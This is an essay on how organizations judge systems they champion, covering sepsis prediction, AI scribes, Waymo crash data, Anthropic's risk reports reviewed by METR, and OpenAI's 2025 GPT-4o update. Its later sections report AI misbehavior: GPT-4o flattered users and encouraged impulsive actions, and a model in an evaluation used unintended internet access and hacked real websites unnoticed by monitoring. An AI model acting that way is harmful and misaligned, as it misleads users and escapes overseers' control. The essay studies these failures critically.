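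Epic and Michigan had defined sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was imprecise. The Michigan team used clinical criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare.

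The model also counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises at 12:15, and the hospital later bills for sepsis. A test that compares scores with bills could count this as a successful prediction, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

Researchers also found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside estimates of the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

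Different settings can therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If Epic's three sites had been typical and its definition neutral, outside results should have fallen both above and below Epic's range. The best only matched the top of that range, and the meta-analysis found a pooled AUC of 0.65 across 922,754 patients. Epic's definition favored its product, but Epic may have chosen it because billing codes are the cheapest way to label hundreds of thousands of records.

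Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Each hospital trains the new version on its own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3 (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Its AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own sites. The old version's AUCs on the same patients were 0.65 to 0.84.

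Some of that improvement may come from judging the new version by the definition it was trained on, but the developer's figures held up this time. Andrew Wong was the lead author of both the 2021 and the 2026 study, so hostility toward Epic probably doesn't explain the first result.

Wong and colleagues left patients who already had sepsis by the end of the first hour out of the new figures, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases catches only about 42 percent of the total. Doctors may recognize many of these early cases without a model, but a hospital that reported only the 60 percent would overstate the share of all cases the model catches. At that threshold, still only 13 to 26 percent of the encounters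 the model flagged involved sepsis.

The researchers in both studies worked mainly at hospitals that used the model, so adopters can produce severe evaluations. These researchers had access to the records and weren't selling anything. But many adopters don't evaluate their systems. A 2025 survey in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong and colleagues found that about 61 percent of US hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version of the model.

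### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note. Health systems adopted scribes quickly. One reported that more than 7,000 physicians had used them in over 2.5 million encounters within 14 months, according to *Beyond human ears*. The same article describes an early evaluation of 45 clinicians in which scribes saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment.

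Early evaluations often looked at small groups of keen users. One of the seven studies reviewed in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reported 28.8 percent less documentation time among 19 clinicians, all of whom had used the scribe in more than 60 percent of their visits. This is a reasonable way to measure what the tool does for people who like it, but a hospital that relied on the result when buying licenses for everyone would expect too much.

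The review also covers a study of 3,442 physicians that shows why a comparison group matters. Physicians who used a scribe went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per note, a saving of 30 seconds. But physicians in the same setting who did not use one went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, a saving of 18 seconds. Only about 12 seconds of the saving can therefore be attributed to the scribe. Over 20 visits a day that is 4 minutes, whereas an estimate based on the users alone would have been 10. A different setting can't explain the gap between these estimates, and even an unbiased evaluator could make the larger one by comparing users only with their own past and so attributing to the tool whatever else changed.

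Larger studies with comparison groups have found bigger time savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports on a study of 8,581 clinicians at five institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of 73 seconds per encounter in an emergency department, after adjusting for differences between patients. Neither study assigned scribes at random, so clinicians who expected to benefit may have been more likely to use them.

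*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a much larger figure from simulated visits, where documentation took 69 percent less time. The setting is a likely cause of the difference, since a staged visit lacks the interruptions and complicated histories of a real clinic.

In a two-month randomized trial that Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA Health published in 2025, 238 physicians received one of two AI scribes, DAX or Nabla, or worked as usual. The Nabla group spent 9.5 percent less time on notes than the physicians without a scribe. The DAX group spent 1.7 percent less, which was not statistically significant. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving per use may have been larger. Both scribes improved scores on a well-being questionnaire, and DAX also made physicians' work feel less demanding (*Emergency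 Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*). But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers.

UCLA's own staff ran this trial, so it was an internal evaluation too. Random assignment prevented enthusiasts from choosing the scribe group, and a computer log recorded the time, so a champion would have had little chance to influence the main result.

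The evidence on errors is much weaker, because health systems have measured the benefit with computer logs but the harm mostly by asking users. Scribes can omit details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or invent content. A tired physician will probably catch an invented diagnosis more often than a missing remark about chest pain. The UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant mistakes happened occasionally, but, as with Copilot, users' reports don't provide an error rate.

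### Who signs an NHS safety case?

In England, a hospital or clinic that wants to use an AI scribe has to write its own clinical safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This requirement comes from DCB0160, the National Health Service (NHS) standard for organizations deploying health software, and its current version dates from 2018. The manufacturer writes a separate safety case under a companion standard, DCB0129.

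Under DCB0160, the organization appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The officer oversees a log of possible hazards and approves the safety case report. Senior management then authorizes the launch and accepts the remaining risk.

The standard emphasizes competence more than independence. It allows the officer to work for the organization and to have helped choose the system, so a doctor who spent a year persuading the hospital to buy an AI scribe could also approve its safety case. In that respect the rule is weaker than the US government's M-25-21, which at least requires a reviewer who did not help develop the system.

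But the officer also has something to lose by approving an unsafe system, because registered clinicians answer to a professional regulator and can lose the right to practice. An ordinary project manager lacks this personal reason to take hazards seriously. The incentive works only if someone can later trace a harm to the safety case, which could be difficult when the harm comes from an omission in a medical note.

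### Watson at MD Anderson

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is an older example of a hospital with a powerful internal sponsor. In 2012 it began working with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, which was meant to use IBM's Watson system to recommend cancer treatments. Lynda Chin, who chaired the center's genomic medicine department, led the project. Her husband, Ronald DePinho, was the center's president at the time.

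The University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, published an audit in late 2016. MD Anderson had paid outside firms more than $62 million, and the system was not in clinical use. The auditors found that the center had set several contract fees just below the amount that would have required board approval. The project had also bypassed the IT department's usual approval process.

This audit examined purchasing, and the auditors stated explicitly that they were giving no opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities. People often cite it as proof that Watson gave bad medical advice, which it did not assess. The project's team had presented encouraging accuracy results at a cancer conference in 2014, but no independent group seems to have published a test of the same system. So nobody can say whether the team's results were biased or would have carried over to ordinary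 patients.

The audit shows that a sponsor with enough authority can get a project past people who would normally question it. Their job was to check money and software rather than medical safety, but a technology department might have asked early on how the system would work with the hospital's records. MD Anderson later switched to Epic's record system, and the Watson pilot didn't work with it.

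### Waymo's studies of its own cars

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its employees publish studies of how often the cars crash. The company built the system, operates it and earns the fares, so it has a larger stake in the results than a hospital that buys an AI scribe.

*Comparison of Waymo rider only crash data*, an early study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles and reported 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Waymo's published figures now cover 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and show 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

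Waymo compares its cars with human drivers by crashes per million miles. Federal rules require it to report its crashes, including many that a human driver would never report to the police. For human drivers, Waymo uses police records and government estimates of miles driven. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

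Each of these adjustments is defensible, and the second and third make Waymo look better. In January 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quoted Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and lacked the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download the data, and that reviewers at the newsletter Understanding AI had found occasional errors in the reports. The article disclosed that its writer's wife works at Google. One of those reviewers, Timothy Lee, still thought the analysis would be "more credible if it didn't come from Waymo".

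In July an outside group published one. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. Instead of raising the human crash rate, they read the reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars and removed those a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. They found 68 percent fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers over 50 million miles. For injury crashes, their result was almost the same as Waymo's:

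| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's figures, to June 2026 | IIHS, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, all cities | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Difference | 90% fewer | 76% fewer |

The San Francisco result depends heavily on which human crash rate is used. Waymo's is more than five times as high as the one IIHS used. The correction for unreported crashes explains less than half of that difference. Much of the rest is probably because IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo concentrated on the streets its cars use. Waymo's choice seems more relevant, but it also makes Waymo look better. Even with the less favorable number from each column, 0.67 for Waymo and 1.27 for people, Waymo has 47 percent fewer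 injury crashes.

The IIHS method relies on judgment, so it could have introduced errors of its own. The researchers counted 64 of 372 eligible crashes by Waymo's driverless cars. To match the human rate, they would have had to count about 203, more than half. They also included 39 crashes they were unsure about, a choice that disadvantaged Waymo. A modest bias in their coding could therefore change the size of Waymo's advantage but could hardly eliminate it.

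Waymo's cars also drive many miles empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 involving an occupied car. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries at the same rate as those with occupied cars, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, which is still only about a third of the human rate over the same distance. Waymo adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and it reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment.

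The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Zipper reported that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, while American drivers average about 80 million miles per death. The Argument objected that this compares crashes with deaths. One death can involve several vehicles, so counting it against each of them makes each look more dangerous. In one of the two crashes, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. The objection is right, but correcting the comparison doesn't settle the question, because average drivers would cause only three or four deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for one.

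IIHS had some ties to Waymo. Two of its three researchers had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo employees. They also took the mileage from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study by Waymo's staff, and judged crashes from descriptions that the companies had written and partly redacted. An outsider relying on this material could catch a mistake in Waymo's arithmetic but might miss a false report.

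Companies have given regulators incomplete reports before. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about it. General Motors closed Cruise the following year, so a company has strong reasons not to hide a serious crash, but misreported mileage might be harder to detect.

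Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, but its competitors don't, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so researchers can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. A company with good results has more reason to publish them, so Waymo's record provides little evidence about driverless cars in general. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal data collection, and Waymo supports stronger reporting rules.

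The small differences between Waymo's results and the outside ones seem to come mostly from the choice of comparison, and there is little sign of serious bias. The setting limits the conclusion more, since both analyses exclude freeways and neither covers a city with much snow. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behavior that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses.

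Outsiders can test Waymo's claims because a federal rule requires the crash reports, the company publishes the miles, and a crash is harder to relabel than an error in a medical note. But Waymo decides whether to release new software before any crash data exists for it, using its own safety case, which includes validation test results. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over the next 5 million miles, the expected number of injury crashes would rise from about 3.4 to 6.7. An unchanged system would still have 7 or more about 5 percent of the time, so outsiders might need many more miles, and more injuries, to be sure that the rate had risen.

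## How do AI developers judge models that their own staff build and use?

AI developers have to judge new models before the public has used them, much as Waymo has to approve new software before it has any crash data. The developers' task is harder in one respect, because the disasters they worry about most have never happened, so there are no records to check against. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated one of these risks "very low", mainly because its employees thought the latest model couldn't replace a junior colleague. METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the rating. By August Anthropic was so close to a warning threshold that its wording mattered, and in November it announced that it had met the threshold. OpenAI made a plainer mistake in April 2025, when it released a flattering version of ChatGPT's main model even though some testers felt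 uneasy.

### Sixteen opinions about an entry-level job

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it explains how large it thinks the risks from its own models are. One of these risks is that AI models will do research themselves and make technology advance faster than anyone can manage. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave this risk the lowest rating of the four it covered. The report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

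The argument was that if Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it could not automate AI research. And if it could not automate research in the field Anthropic knows best, it probably could not do so in other dangerous fields either.

Anthropic had tests for the first step, but Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of them, scoring close to the maximum, so those tests couldn't show what it was unable to do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which it asked whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

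Asking the staff was sensible because they knew what the job involved and, having worked with the model, were likely to know where it failed. But they were also judging their employer's product, and their answers would affect how the company had to treat it.

### How the survey leaned

Anthropic gave METR the questions from its employee survey, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes them in detail. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 stands for AI Safety Level 4, a tier for more dangerous models in Anthropic's policy. The introduction said that employees' answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model belonged in that tier. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who did expect to see them had to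 disagree with the heading.

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. If all 16 had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could soon do the job, Anthropic would still have got a unanimous result in its favor. METR recommended adding an answer such as "below 1 percent", or letting people write in any number.

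Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up with the other five by direct message and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

That sentence was inaccurate because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but as METR objected, the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not say. Anthropic agreed to correct this, so METR dropped the point from the updated version of its review.

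The follow-ups have the same weakness as the benefits manager's decision to recheck only the summaries marked as wrong. If five people could misread the question in one direction, some of the other 11 might have misread it in the other, and nobody followed up with them.

METR thought employees might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than in a survey. But it had no reason to expect that the pressure in these conversations had been strong, and it considered the problem minor. It had seen only summaries of the conversations.

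### A right conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but concluded that the evidence in the risk report was inadequate to establish this. If it had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the rating.

METR based its confidence on other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do research in the relevant fields, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating one of them. Anthropic had also sent METR further material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which supported the same conclusion.

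Most of that evidence came from outside Anthropic or appeared only after the release. In February, the company could not have cited months of public use. Its conclusion was right, but a manager who approves a safe system after testing it on 20 easy cases is also right. The company's method could have passed a model closer to the threshold.

Anthropic also wrote in its summary that Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields, but in the passage METR reviewed, it claimed only that the model was not at that point "or very close to" it. The survey can't support the stronger wording, because it counts 45 percent as "unlikely".

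METR's more important objection was to the argument itself, so a better survey would not have answered it. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but progress could still accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose what to study. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. Later evidence supports this objection, since the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in the autumn came mainly from AI helping people with their research.

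### Two biases that pull apart

At the lending agency, the manager's enthusiasm and self-interest both make her more likely to judge the fraud model safe. If she overrates the model, she will think it safer than it is. She also gains if it passes.

Anthropic's employees were answering a different kind of question, because the danger was that the model might be too capable. Someone who overrates the model will say it can almost do a researcher's job, which makes the risk look larger, while wanting the model released without extra restrictions is a reason to say it can't. The same person can both overrate the model and want it released.

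Suppose an employee would put the chance of replacing a junior researcher at 30 percent if she were unbiased. Enthusiasm raises her estimate to 45 percent, and her interest in release lowers it to 35. On Anthropic's survey, all three estimates fall under the same answer, so neither bias would be visible. If enthusiasm added 35 points instead of 15, she would reach 55 percent, choose a more alarming answer and get a message asking what she meant. The follow-ups could therefore correct too much enthusiasm but not too much reluctance to raise an alarm.

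METR cited its own productivity trial as a reason to distrust staff surveys about AI. The programmers in that trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. If Anthropic's staff had the same bias, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, so their mostly negative answers should be more reassuring. METR's other doubt seems stronger. METR was especially skeptical that people who hadn't spent much time with a model could estimate the most it might achieve with better tools.

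Employees may also have had reasons for a low answer that were unrelated to releasing the model. Researchers know how much of their work never appears in a job description, and few people like to say that software could replace a colleague.

Anthropic could measure part of this by sending half of its staff the original survey and the other half a version with a neutral title. Sixteen people would be too few, because even if five of eight gave an alarming answer under the neutral title and one of eight did under the original, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time.

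Enthusiasm for a model and an interest in releasing it bias judgments in opposite directions only when the danger is the model's capability. Anthropic also assesses whether its models might sabotage its work, and an employee who admires a model may trust it too much in that assessment. Both biases then favor judging the model safe, as they do at the lending agency.

### Not yet a factor of two

By summer Anthropic was asking how much AI had accelerated its research. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models up to July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products and internal systems.

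In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A speed-up of either 1.2 or 1.97 would fit that description. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version, which METR could read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

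The gap between 1.97 and 2 makes almost no practical difference. A year at 1.97 times the old pace produces 23.6 months' worth of progress, compared with 24 at twice the pace. But Anthropic's policy had a threshold at two, so this small gap determined whether the company had reached it, much as one relabeled summary could determine whether the benefits office could start using its system.

A rough calculation shows that the estimate left considerable doubt about whether the true acceleration factor was above two. In its later analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores, METR gave a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation assumes that the company's uncertainty in August was about that wide, that the interval was a 95 percent one, and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With a central estimate of 1.97, the chance that the true factor was above two would be about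 46 percent. If Anthropic was right that 1.97 was probably too high, and the best guess was 1.8, the chance would still be about 25 percent.

Anthropic's public sentence fairly reported its best estimate. Anthropic may also have had a good reason to lower that estimate, because staff who like a tool tend to exaggerate how much it helps. But such a correction is easy for a company to accept when it also keeps the company below its threshold. Outsiders who saw only the public version could not judge whether the correction was reasonable, because they didn't know how close the estimate was to the threshold.

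### A reworded threshold

Anthropic had also changed the threshold. Between the February and August reports, it issued at least three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous (Anthropic, 2026). The latest version took effect on July 8, a week before the end of the period covered by the August report.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, paraphrases the July wording as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

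Both conditions leave room for judgment. Suppose a company's models improved by an average of 12 points a year on some index before AI helped, with a fastest sustained stretch of 15 points a year, and now improve by 24 points a year. Progress has sped up by a factor of 2 compared with the earlier average, but by 1.6 compared with the fastest stretch. The choice of baseline matters in Anthropic's case because the company had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which METR acknowledged could make the later acceleration look larger.

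Anthropic invited suspicion by rewriting its AI research threshold shortly before reporting that it was just under it. But the new wording doesn't obviously favor the company. It counts what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, which makes the threshold easier to cross. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the new threshold "harder to parse but fine". He was more worried about the new threshold for novel biological weapons, which covers only models that could substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways a model might help.

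Mowshowitz also expects that if any leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would rather developers honored it anyway, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a limit should not count. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants much stronger reasons for loosening them when a release is pending.

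### November

Anthropic's position changed quickly in early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the acceleration threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two |
| Mid-August | Private version of the report | Central estimate just below two; above two seemed plausible |
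| Early November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it by July 15 |
| November 9 | Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company had met it |

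METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but disagrees about the threshold, which METR thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed. METR calls the threshold an early warning, and a good early warning comes before the danger, so Anthropic could have crossed it while the risk was still low.

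METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and saw results from newer models than the August report could consider. Those results made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump, so three more months of evidence may explain part of the difference between the two verdicts. But the private version of Anthropic's August report had already called a factor above two plausible, so the later evidence can't explain why the public version left that out.

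Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two rows of the table don't contradict each other, because one document concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall direction. Anthropic based its announcement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which the July wording allowed. So it declared the threshold met before it thought any released model had reached it.

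It is hard to say whether Anthropic's interests by then favored announcing that it had crossed the threshold or denying it. Wanting to release models without extra duties would be a reason to deny it. But a company that sells shares can be sued for leaving an important risk out of its prospectus, and some investors may be pleased to learn that its research is accelerating. Both would be reasons to announce it. The timing suggests that METR's findings may also have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic had told investors before METR published that it might soon meet the threshold.

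Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, oversees the policy and is also a co-founder of the company, so he has about as strong a connection to its success as anyone could. Brinsa reports that McCandlish publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

### When outsiders can't measure it either

METR has no stake in Anthropic's releases, but it has also struggled to measure the company's models. In June 2026 it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be confident. Anthropic had run into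 the same problem in February, when the tests were too easy to rule anything out.

Different measurements of the same model can also support different conclusions. The August report covers "Model 2", which Anthropic built only for internal use. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. An evaluator could make Model 2 seem more or less alarming by choosing which result to emphasize. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may not have trained it in general skills that its staff didn't need.

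METR could agree with the February verdict on Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used that model for months. There is no such evidence for a model like Model 2, which nobody outside Anthropic can use. METR neither requested nor received access to try the company's unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews instead. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see all of it.

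### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Having more numbers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised users too much, and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in the post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

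OpenAI's standard tests of the update had generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare how users react to different versions, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who spent time talking to it thought it "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had tested well. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

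None of the tests OpenAI used before a release measured sycophancy. Flattery would have helped the model pass the A/B tests, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also started training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which it believed had weakened the training that kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had a commercial stake in that measure, since satisfied users are more likely to stay. That stake could have influenced what the company chose to measure, even if nobody misjudged the results. The benefits manager made a similar choice when she wrote a checklist that ignored omissions.

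The testers' warning didn't need to be very reliable to be worth acting on, because OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week while it looked into the complaint. Still, it is easy to overrate their unease in hindsight. Experts who try every update probably feel quite often that something is slightly off, and most of those updates may turn out fine. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behavior even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good.

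OpenAI's account is also an internal evaluation. The company attributes the mistake to gaps in testing and says little about commercial pressure, which would be more embarrassing to admit. The testing explanation fits the facts OpenAI disclosed, but outsiders can't check how the company weighed the release against a delay.

### Stake, haste or weak tests?

In February, Anthropic used employees' opinions in place of tests that no longer worked. OpenAI gave good test results more weight than its employees' opinions. Both companies gave most weight to the evidence that favored going ahead, as one would expect if a stake in the outcome affected the decision. But two cases can't establish a pattern, especially since outsiders rarely hear about the models a company decides not to release.

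The details of the February survey are somewhat better evidence. Its title, the heading of the main table, the one-sided follow-ups and the miscounted answer all made the result look safer. So did Anthropic's summary, which mentioned improvements to the software around the model but left out that the survey had asked only about "modest" ones. If each of these five faults had been equally likely to make the result look safer or less safe, all five would have made it look safer only about 3 percent of the time.

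That figure makes the case for bias look stronger than it is. METR was checking whether Anthropic had understated the risk, so it was less likely to notice faults that overstated it. The same few people probably wrote the survey and the summary, so the faults weren't independent. METR also classed four of the five as minor. The faults could reflect sincere bias, but they could also reflect a team that expected a negative answer and wrote its questions accordingly. They aren't evidence that anyone concealed a result, since Anthropic had published the five initial answers itself.

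Haste could produce much of the same pattern without bias. A company can survey 16 people in a day or two, but research tasks hard enough to challenge a new model take far longer to build. By the time they are ready, the next model may be able to solve nearly all of them. But haste comes partly from having a stake in the model, because a company hurries when it expects to lose customers or its lead by waiting. METR was also in a hurry when it tested Mythos 5, but it told readers that its assessment was preliminary.

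Weak tests probably mattered most in all of these cases. If Anthropic had had a reliable test of whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, the title of a survey would have made little difference. Better tests would also make it harder for evaluators' stake in a model to influence their verdict.

### What the companies disclosed

Outsiders can make nearly all of these criticisms only because the companies supplied the material. Anthropic disclosed that five employees had first answered differently, gave METR the survey questions and let it read the private version of the August report. Anthropic also posts marked-up copies of its policy that show which words have changed.

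Anthropic made some admissions voluntarily in its August report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of them. For 11 months, the filters that detect requests for help with biological weapons did not cover conversations between Claude and contractors rating its answers. As a result, Anthropic marked down its own February verdict. That verdict had depended on which safeguards were running, which should be much easier to establish than what a model might achieve in three months.

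In another example from Mowshowitz, Anthropic had argued that it would notice serious misbehavior because it monitors its models. But in one evaluation, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude has no career to protect, but its review can't count as independent because Anthropic trained it. According to Mowshowitz, the review still raised the concern that training may have affected the results of the company's misalignment tests, which would make good results weaker evidence that the model is trustworthy.

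Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the risk reports but ended up with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic, provided it was not leaving out the worst mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected the company to publish them. A developer that discloses less will attract less of this criticism, so the number of known faults is a poor guide to which company judges its own models most honestly.

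## What makes an internal safety verdict more trustworthy?

Disclosure lets outsiders criticize a verdict afterwards, but an organization can also design the evaluation to reduce the influence of a champion's stake. The simplest way is to set the pass mark before the test. Bringing in people further removed from the champion is a stronger remedy, but they usually cost more and know less about the system. The best evidence for this remedy comes from a trial of pollution audits in India, where auditors reported much more truthfully when the plants they inspected no longer chose and paid them. AI developers still choose their outside evaluators and sometimes pay them.

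### Rules fixed before the test

Suppose the lending agency will tolerate one serious error per 1,000 loans and tries its fraud model on 1,000 loans. It could agree beforehand to stop the trial at the third serious error. A model that just met the standard would trigger the stop about 8 percent of the time, and one that made five errors per 1,000 would trigger it about 88 percent of the time. The manager then wouldn't have to decide, after the third false accusation, whether the errors were bad luck.

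Some experimental evidence supports such rules. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that students put less money into a failing product if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course. The rule takes almost no effort to write, though it would stop a few acceptable models.

The rule's weakness is that whoever wrote it can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI research. The agency could reduce this risk by putting another office in charge of the rule and publishing any change with the reason for it. Even then, errors that nobody notices would not count toward the three.

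### Someone to argue for stopping

In a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article, Isabelle Royer described two French companies, the lens maker Essilor and the building materials company Lafarge, that spent years on failing new products. Enthusiasm had spread from the products' champions to their colleagues until hardly anyone asked for evidence. Each company stopped after a manager demanded hard data and argued for ending the project. Royer called such managers exit champions and wanted companies to value them as much as they value ordinary champions.

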